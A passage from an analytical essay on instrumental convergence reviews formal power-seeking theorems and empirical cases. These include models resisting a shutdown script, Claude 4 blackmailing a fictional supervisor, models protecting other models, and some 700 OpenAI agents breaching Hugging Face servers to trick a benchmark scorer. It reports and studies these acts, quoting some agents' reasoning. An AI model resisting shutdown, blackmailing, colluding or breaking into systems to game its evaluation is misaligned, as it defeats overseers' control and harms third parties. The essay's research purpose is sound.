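Thorstad's other objection is that the counts are "motivationally inert". On the map with three exits, he gives the pit, which represents shutdown, a reward of 3. Both rooms on the left are worth 2, both rooms on the right 1, and everything else 0. An agent with these values should shut itself down. If we swap the rewards of the pit and R2, it should go right, and if we swap those of the pit and L1, it should go left.

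There are 1,680 ways to assign these rewards to the map's eight states. At γ = 1, shutdown is strictly best in only 321 of them, or about 19%. But the agent maximises the values it has, and what it would do with other values doesn't affect its choice.

Thorstad thinks the count must therefore be about luck. On this reading, an agent that wants to shut down could easily have ended up with one of the permuted value functions, so if we train many such agents, many of them will avoid shutdown. He doubts this for agents that can learn values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A different upbringing might in principle have reversed those numbers, but he doesn't think he came close to becoming a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more permutations that favour crime, but it doesn't make him much more likely to commit a crime.

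Turner has argued nearly the opposite, that the more ways designers could have made a mistake, the more likely it is that they made one. Which view is right depends on how mistakes happen. Pilots aim for a particular airport and have good instruments, so the number of airports in a country has little effect on how often they land at the wrong one. The number would matter much more if they flew without instruments and landed wherever they came down.

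Thorstad's analogy assumes that an agent capable of learning what people value will also come to value it. Bostrom denies that intelligence guarantees this, since his orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Thorstad's evidence includes a conversation with the language model GPT-4o. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise an absurd reading of its instructions and reject it in conversation, but it is much weaker evidence about what a system would do if it could act on such a plan.

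### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow grants for the sake of argument that we know nothing about an agent's desires, and asks what we could still predict. His agent, Sia, is superintelligent and maximises expected utility. A function D scores each possible world by how well it satisfies her desires.

Gallow treats these numbers as random and assumes that all worlds have the same expected value, that a world's value is as likely to be a given amount above that expected value as below it, and that the values of different worlds are independent.

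Any two of Sia's available acts then have an equal chance of being the better one. Convergence is still possible, because one of three or more acts can be the most likely to be best. Suppose that Sia's value for each world is drawn from the same normal distribution, and that she can choose between two acts with certain results and a third whose result depends on a fair coin. The third act's expected utility is an average, so it is less likely than the others to be very high or very low. Sia chooses it about 30% of the time, and each of the others about 35%. In general, Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance.

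She is also biased towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose she must take one of ten prizes, offered on successive days, and the game ends when she takes one. If all the prizes have the same distribution of values, the first has only a one in ten chance of being the best, so she will usually wait. By the same reasoning, the chance that she writes "a" first in the closed conversation is 4/5, because four of her five plans begin with "a". Any two plans are equally likely to be the better one, so she favours "a" only because more plans begin with it.

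However, this depends on what counts as a choice. Gallow thinks a world should specify which acts Sia chooses, since she may care about that. He calls such worlds "grand worlds" and says that Turner and colleagues and Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume "small worlds", which leave her choices out. If Sia can still press keys after the conversation closes, and each sequence of presses belongs to a different grand world, then b also begins four plans. The two symbols are then tied, as they are when the state includes a log of keystrokes. If closing the conversation ends her choices, the count is four to one again. For Ofer's chatbot, which nothing can stop from sending messages, the bias towards later choices that Gallow describes gives no reason to prefer any opening message.

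Gallow also shows that a bias towards more choices isn't the same as a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of her plans begin with playing, so she is much more likely to play than to stop straight away. This is because she can value stopping safely now differently from stopping safely after one or two rounds. An agent that cared only about being alive at the end would take the safe option.

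The third bias is towards keeping one's desires, which Turner's model leaves out. Suppose a robot can keep its desires and choose tea or coffee tomorrow, or accept new desires that will make it choose tea. The robot may care about the change itself, so tea with new desires counts as a different result from tea with the old ones. That makes three possible results, and two of them involve keeping its desires. If the values of all three are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two times in three. Gallow doesn't claim that this holds for every decision. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

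Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology, cognitive enhancement or survival. Resources may allow more choices, but plans that involve gathering them may leave more to chance. When discussing a draft of the paper online, Gallow said he had no idea whether the bias towards having more choices or the bias against leaving things to chance would be stronger in a particular case. He is equally unsure whether either would favour eliminating humanity. People might threaten Sia's later choices, but they also create choices for her, and their reaction to an attack would be hard to predict.

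### Tarsney's four kinds of power

Tarsney also starts from ignorance about an agent's goals but makes weaker assumptions. His agent moves through a finite decision tree to one of at least three final outcomes. He assumes that all permutations of the agent's utilities are equally likely, that no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, and that the agent almost certainly doesn't value every outcome equally. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent.

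For Tarsney, an agent's power is the set of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. He compares these sets in four ways:

| Relation | When position A gives more power than position B | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B does, and more | Is more likely to choose A than B |
| Interiority | A extends what B offers in every direction | Almost certainly chooses A |
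| Permuted inclusion | The condition for inclusion holds after relabelling outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose A as B |
| Permuted interiority | The condition for interiority holds after relabelling outcomes | Is more likely to choose A than B |

In the closed conversation, no continuation after a has the same result as closing it, so only a relabelling can fit what b offers into what a offers. Permuted inclusion then guarantees only that a is at least as likely as b, which is weaker than the four-to-one count. Now suppose that closing the conversation has the same lasting result as writing aaa, perhaps because the customer buys nothing either way. This is inclusion, so no goal strictly favours b. With independent uniform rewards, there is a 3/4 chance that the best outcome requires a. Otherwise the chatbot is indifferent, and if it then picks at random, it writes a with probability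 7/8 overall.

Tarsney uses inclusion to explain why survival is useful. A destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery, and, with some idealisation, a surviving agent could bring about the same lottery by doing nothing.

Interiority is closer to gathering resources. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and writing *a* first gets the chatbot an assistant that brings about the outcome the chatbot wants nine times in ten. Otherwise, one of the three happens at random. Writing *b* first gets it an assistant that succeeds only half the time, with the same random result otherwise. Unless the chatbot values all three outcomes equally, it does better on average with *a*. If it values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, it expects 0.93 after *a* and 0.67 after *b*, so it would accept a risk of up to 28% of getting nothing in order to have the better assistant.

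Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. Tarsney answers, in part, that even a simple result can show that an agent would make a sacrifice or take a risk to gain power. He admits that real choices rarely meet the conditions for inclusion or interiority, because most of them require giving something up.

Tarsney would model both assistants as able to produce the same three outcomes, with an agent that doesn't care which one it used. In Gallow's grand worlds, the agent may care, so the outcomes after a and b are all different. If the agent's desires are independent and normally distributed, it would choose the better assistant slightly less than two-thirds of the time.

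If goals can depend on the whole transcript, the branches of a regular tree have no endings in common, so neither inclusion nor interiority can hold between them. Relabelling turns each branch into the other, so Tarsney's agent is equally likely to choose either. The example with the assistants requires different texts to lead to the same outcomes, which can happen when an agent's goals are about deliveries rather than the text.

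Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what his agent is more likely to choose. Take four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and get one of the other three at random. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 gets 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 gets only 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Both patterns treat the outcomes symmetrically, so symmetry alone can't determine which position is better for most goals. (If the four values are independent draws from one continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean, each position is better half the time. Gallow's extra assumptions can settle a comparison that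 Tarsney's leave open.)

Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would tempt most agents unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. In a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet life, he thinks convergence may be little help in predicting what agents will do.

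### Decision rules that can be steered

Gallow and Tarsney assume that agents maximise expected utility, but Turner's counting argument also works for many other decision rules. In his example, a robot chooses between a cherry, an apple and a banana. For any utility function, at least two thirds of the ways to rearrange its utilities among the fruits make it optimal to take the apple or the banana, because we can swap the cherry's utility with either of theirs.

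Now suppose the robot is a satisficer, which picks at random among the fruits that are good enough. The fruits have utilities of 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and anything worth at least 2 is good enough. In four of the six possible orders, the cherry qualifies along with one other fruit, so the robot takes it half the time. In the other two, it never takes the cherry. Averaged over all six, it takes the cherry one time in three, exactly as often as an optimal robot would.

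In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) call satisficing a retargetable decision rule. Under such a rule, if the utilities of the cherry and the apple are swapped, the robot must be at least as likely to choose the apple as it was to choose the cherry before. It must also be at least as likely to choose from a larger set of fruits as from any smaller set within it. Turner showed that every rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities meets these conditions, even one that always picks the worst option.

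The result therefore still favours a in the closed conversation if the chatbot is a satisficer, because a leads to four endings and b leads to one. The result also extends to satisficers for a text-only agent that nothing can silence, but the tie remains. Each branch contains a copy of the other, so retargetability favours neither.

Retargetability also explains why clumsy agents don't seem to seek power. Reaching a randomly chosen outcome usually takes careful steps, which random actions don't supply. For example, the chatbot that writes ten symbols jams its keyboard if the first is b. If it presses keys at random, it will jam the keyboard half the time. If it instead picks one of the 513 possible transcripts at random and then writes it, it will avoid jamming the keyboard 512 times in 513.

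Some procedures aren't retargetable in this way. An agent that imitates people copies what they did, whatever utility function someone writes down for it. A learning algorithm may also fail to find the outcomes that a new reward favours. In Turner's hypothetical example, only two of a trillion actions lead to a particular outcome. A learner that tries 100 actions at random has about a 1 in 5 billion chance of trying either, so rewarding that outcome would almost certainly have no effect.

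The number of possible texts therefore makes it hard to apply the theorem to trained text-writing agents. If only a few long messages would give an agent control over computers, a learner that starts with random text will almost never discover them. A model that has already learned to write from human text doesn't search blindly. But its training also makes some messages far more likely than others, so the symmetry that the count needs may still be missing.

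### Goals that fit the training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, addresses Thorstad's complaint that the original model leaves out training. Krakovna and Kramar count only goals compatible with the rewards an agent received. They define a goal as a set of internal representations of outcomes the agent favours or disfavours, and draw the agent's goal uniformly from the compatible ones.

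Their example of such a set comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the far end during training, "get the coin" and "reach the far end" both fit the rewards, and only a level with the coin somewhere else can distinguish the two goals.

Krakovna and Kramar apply Turner's counting argument by showing that they can retarget the agent away from shutdown without changing any of the rewards it received in training. So for every goal that is compatible with those rewards and favours shutdown, there are other compatible goals that don't favour it.

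Suppose the chatbot meets a new kind of customer, and training hasn't fixed the reward for closing the conversation or for any of the four endings after a. If the rewards are independent and uniform and γ = 1, a is again optimal with probability 4/5. But if training has already fixed the reward for closing at 0.95, a is optimal only if one of the four new endings is worth more, which has a probability of about 19%. We can't swap the reward for "closed" with another without contradicting the training. The result therefore depends on training leaving the value of shutdown open. Designers may be able to fix that value by rewarding shutdown in many different situations, but this depends on whether the agent treats a new shutdown as the same sort of thing as the earlier ones.

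For a chatbot that nothing can silence, training can make either a or b more likely to be optimal. The two are still equally likely to be optimal if every ending in a new conversation is equally unknown. But if training has fixed the rewards on one branch, which of them is more likely to be optimal depends on how high those rewards are.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that Krakovna and Kramar move the idealisation "from optimality to training-compatibility" without removing it. This seems fair. They no longer assume that the agent is optimal for a reward function chosen in advance, but they do assume that it has learned a goal. Drawing that goal uniformly from the compatible ones is still a way of counting goals, and real training may favour some compatible goals over others, for example because they are simpler.

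### Turner on trained systems

Turner came to put less weight on optimal policies. In his later work on retargetability, he noted that his earlier theorems also didn't account for an agent's uncertainty about its environment. He thought reinforcement learning algorithms of the time wouldn't reliably produce policies that seek power in the real world, because those policies wouldn't reach or reason about situations where they could gain it. He also said this later work didn't formally settle when trained systems would seek power.

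According to *The Veto Variable*, Turner has also argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, and this caution applies to his own results. Training uses rewards to adjust a system's parameters, but the trained system need not have reward as its goal. A dog that gets biscuits for sitting may come to sit out of habit, without ever trying to open the biscuit tin. If trained systems are like this, counting reward functions is not the same as counting their goals.

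This caution applies less to retargetability than to the theorems about optimal policies, because retargetability requires only that changing the reward changes what the trained system does. Researchers could test for it in a text-only system by training one copy with rewards for ordinary messages and another with the same rewards moved to messages that gain influence. They would then check whether the second copy sends influence-gaining messages at least as often as the first sends ordinary ones.

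## Do language-model agents that act only through text seek power?

Language-model agents acting only through text have bypassed a shutdown script, blackmailed a fictional supervisor and broken into a real company's servers. In most of these cases, they seem to have sought influence to complete one assigned task. An agent that keeps itself running to finish a quiz behaves as Bostrom's argument for self-preservation suggests, but one task can't show whether agents would do the same with most other goals. Some of the behaviour may also come from habits or stories the models learned in training.

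### Which of the model's assumptions hold

A language model writes by choosing tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed list that typically has tens of thousands of entries. The list doesn't change during a conversation, so in this sense every language model has a fixed action set. The software around the model determines what the tokens do. In a plain chat they only appear on a screen, but if the software treats certain strings as commands, the model can use the same tokens to buy a train ticket, run a program or send an email.

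None of these systems has fixed influence:

| | Plain chat model | Model with tools | Long-running agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed action set? | Yes | Yes, if we count tokens as actions; not always, if we count commands | Same as for a model with tools |
| What can end its influence | The user stops reading | The session ends, or someone withdraws a permission | Its operators stop the run, or its budget runs out |
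| What can increase its influence | The reader comes to trust it | A login or a means of payment | Saved notes, money, or other agents that act on its messages |

The plain chat model is the closest to Ofer's text-only agent, but it can stop writing by choosing a token that ends the reply. Suppose the three-symbol chatbot had a third key that ended the transcript immediately. It could then produce 15 transcripts, of which one is empty, two have one symbol, four have two and eight have three. If each transcript has an independent uniform reward and γ = 1, stopping immediately is optimal with probability 1/15, and writing all three symbols is optimal with probability 8/15.

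With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, only about one possible reply in 50,000 stops short of the length limit. Optimal chat models with random goals would therefore almost always write until they reached the limit. Real chat models usually stop after a few paragraphs, because their training rewarded answers that people found useful. Counting all goals equally therefore predicts very poorly whether a chat model will stop before the limit.

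Language-model agents don't quite have fixed capabilities. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes an agent whose policy depends on its prompt, which can include memories and the model's own written reasoning. The agent can therefore change its policy by writing. Removing the instruction to reason before acting reduced the agent's measured influence in a grid puzzle from 0.19 bits to 0.01. In another puzzle, letting the agent remember its last three steps raised its measured influence from about 0.3 bits to 0.4.

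The trained network is the same in all of these cases, but good notes make the agent more capable, and deleting them makes it less capable. Cognitive enhancement, which is absent from Turner's model, is therefore a possible instrumental goal for an agent that only writes text. Gathering information is another, because the agent sees a description of its situation and not the full state.

### Thirteen models and a shutdown script

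Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether thirteen leading models resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls this the most comprehensive such test so far. The researchers asked each model to solve a list of maths problems, and the model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

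OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interfered with its current task. Its rate fell to 2% when the researchers told it that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

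Critics have argued that the original prompt gave the models two conflicting instructions. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, an interpretability team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same environment and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The model stopped resisting once the team told it that complying with shutdown came first. According to Thorstad, the team also eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining that they only had to keep running the command to shut down. The models also didn't resist when the team told them the reason for the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system.

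This last result is hard to reconcile with a general drive to survive, because telling a model that it would be permanently replaced should have made such a drive more visible. The tests are consistent with a narrower kind of self-preservation, in which an agent avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the agent's task. Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for Grok 4's 67%, because the instruction directly addressed the conflict that was supposed to be unclear.

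But the clarified prompts don't count against instrumental convergence. The prompt supplies the agent's goal, so telling a model that shutdown takes priority changes the goal. In the example of the closed conversation, this is like giving "closed" the highest reward, after which an optimal chatbot should write b. In Palisade's results, models avoided shutdown as a means to complete one task, and in the follow-up they stopped doing so when it no longer served their goal.

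Thorstad also objects that the test involved no significant harm, that it was a single study of a single task, and that the problem lay largely with Grok 4. The last objection holds only for prompts that included an instruction to comply. Without it, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

### Blackmail and loyalty to other models

Anthropic's 2025 experiments gave models more context than a quiz does. Thorstad recounts one in which Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

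Anthropic then described a wider set of tests in a post that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces in part. Models from every major provider it tested showed some willingness to do harm when they had enough autonomy and met obstacles to their goals. They resorted to blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic knew of no such case in real-world use at the time.

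The model may have used blackmail to prevent a shutdown that would interrupt its task, or it may have been imitating fiction. An inbox that contains a secret affair and a five o'clock deadline resembles the opening of a thriller, and a model trained on a lot of fiction may be continuing the plot. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion or error, but this fits both explanations, because a model imitating a character in a thriller would also produce strategic reasoning.

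The scenario also presented the model with both the threat and the means of stopping it. Anthropic noted that models might act preventively against a threat that wasn't yet imminent, but the blackmail experiments didn't test this. An agent that collected compromising material before anyone had threatened it would match Bostrom's resource acquisition much more closely, because it would be gathering resources without knowing what it would need them for.

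Imitation is a stronger candidate explanation for the results of a University of California study. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the models in the study acted to preserve other AI models, and did so more often when they knew other models existed in the scenario. The models may be reproducing patterns from human writing, in which people protect relatives and even strangers. The researchers also suggested "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" as an explanation.

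Bostrom's argument for self-preservation explains this behaviour only if the agent needs the other model's help, since otherwise it can achieve its goal whether or not that model survives. If the researchers' suggestions are right, the study is evidence of imitation or of a learned concern for others, not of instrumental convergence.

### A login that helps with 182 tasks

Song and colleagues looked at how agents gain influence rather than how they avoid losing it. Their measure, effective empowerment, is the average over the states an agent visits of

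I(a; s* | s)

Here a is the action the agent takes in state s, s* is the state a random number of steps later, and I is the mutual information between them. Unlike ordinary empowerment, effective empowerment uses the choices the agent actually makes. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state scores zero, even if that action has large effects. Song and colleagues therefore gave the agents many different goals to elicit varied behaviour.

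They first checked their estimates in small puzzles where they could calculate the answer, then tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. In three of its four domains, agents with more effective empowerment tended to earn higher rewards, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. In the fourth, a shopping site, the relationship was flat. Many of the shopping tasks required reasoning about prices, which may have limited the agents more than their ability to navigate the site.

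Agents also gained influence in other ways that did not help them succeed, as the chatbot did with the abandoned printer. On the site modelled on Reddit, 40% of Qwen's runs went to outside websites such as the real Reddit, which raised its influence score without helping it finish the task. In a customer-service test where all the models nearly always failed, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they made up a variety of invalid commands and received a variety of error messages.

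The experiment most relevant to power-seeking used an online shop's administration site. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login, so the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. GPT-4o with a memory of one step logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs, while GPT-4o without memory and GPT-4o-mini never did. The estimated empowerment of typing valid credentials averaged 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid ones. (Mutual information can't be negative, but the approximation can be.)

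Logging in comes closer to being a means sought for many goals than anything in the shutdown tests, since the same login helped with 182 tasks. But Song and colleagues designed the site so that every task required it. The experiment shows that a capable agent can find a means that all its tasks require, but it doesn't measure how often the tasks people assign share such a means.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can gain influence this way without seeking power. A shop clerk who logs in every morning gains control over the stock list, but only because the job requires it.

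### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an AI system can exploit a specified software flaw. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability.

OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

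Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the benchmark. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, also described the intrusion as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scoring program so that they could trick it. Many of the agents were already confident that their task had no proper solution.

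METR's evidence includes the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploration of whatever was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
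| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents acted mainly to understand or gain access to the scorer, and about 30% mainly to find solutions or records. These figures are rough because METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning and didn't check the results in detail. The classifying agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that some of the model's analysis was misleading.

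Two thirds of the agents sought infrastructure or credentials, which looks like the resource acquisition that Bostrom and Omohundro expected. Agents working on different software sought the same things. But all were trying to get a passing score from what they took to be the same kind of scorer, so their goals were much more alike than their tasks. The incident therefore shows many agents seeking the same means for one kind of task.

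Even for that kind of task, being stuck mattered a great deal. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were more likely to join the discussion the longer OpenAI let them reason.

Most of the agents wanted information about how they would be scored, which an agent in Turner's model always has. They guessed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject correct answers obtained by cheating. METR understands that OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks with answers they had already worked out, and an agent that knew the true rules would not have needed the break-in.

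Some agents also gave up their own runs, which a general drive for self-preservation wouldn't predict. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their chances, to gather information for the others. Many of them believed that the scorer would reject them whatever they did. One that still had a very large budget wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This is consistent with narrow self-preservation, because an agent that can't improve its score has nothing to gain by continuing.

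But an agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to help the others either. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool and believes this habit carried over to improvised channels. The explanation resembles the one for models that protect each other, except that the habit would come from training rewards rather than human writing.

Reinforcement may explain part of the break-in too. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found cases in which the model had been rewarded after getting round restrictions to complete a task. Such probing became more common during one training run. The agents may have worked out that outside resources would help them, or they may have repeated what had earned rewards before. Turner's caution that a trained system need not have reward as its goal applies here, although these agents discussed their scores at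 length.

OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. An agent's setting, as well as its task, can therefore affect whether it seeks outside resources.

The 700 agents were not 700 separate tests of the thesis, because most were copies of one model, and they read the same messages and encouraged one another. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined the attack. One of them acknowledged that the attack was outside its task and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

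### How to test the claim about most goals

Testing what most goals favour requires a sample of goals. Palisade's quiz tests only one, however many times it is run. The ExploitGym agents also shared a single objective, and the 182 tasks on the shopping site all involved the same barrier. Researchers would need to keep the interface the same, vary the goals widely, and compare results with and without the cut-off and with and without the resource gain.

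Suppose a language model runs a small shop entirely through text. It first signs one of two contracts, a or b. In the basic version, it then makes two more decisions, each with two options, whichever contract it signed. In the cut-off version, signing b ends its part in the business. In the resource version, signing a brings in enough money for two extra decisions.

These versions match the three-symbol chatbot, the closed conversation and the prepaid account. If every sequence of decisions leads to a different outcome, the outcomes have independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, an optimal agent signs a with these probabilities:

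| | a brings no extra decisions | a brings two extra decisions |
|---|---|---|
| b leaves two decisions | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| b ends the agent's part | 4/5 | 16/17 |

The researchers could first give the model goals as scores for each outcome. This would only check whether it can plan, since the theorems already establish what an optimal agent would do. To test for convergence, they would use goals in ordinary language, drawn from requests people actually make, such as clearing out old stock, keeping one difficult customer happy or closing the accounts by Friday. If the model planned competently and adding the cut-off did not increase how often it signed *a*, that would be evidence against convergence for those goals in that environment.

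With 400 independently drawn goals, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 1/2 from 4/5. Repeating each goal would show how consistent the model is but wouldn't increase the number of goals. The researchers should also swap the names of the contracts at random, in case the model prefers the first one.

Researchers could check for imitation by describing contract b to half of the agents as shutting down an AI and to the other half as closing an order form, while keeping its effects the same. A difference between the two groups would come from the wording rather than the usefulness of staying in business.

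They should also include goals best served by signing b in the cut-off version, such as winding up the shop as quickly as possible. An agent that wants to continue only for the sake of its task should then sign b. If a model understood this and still signed a, it would have to be avoiding the cut-off for some reason other than the goal it was given.
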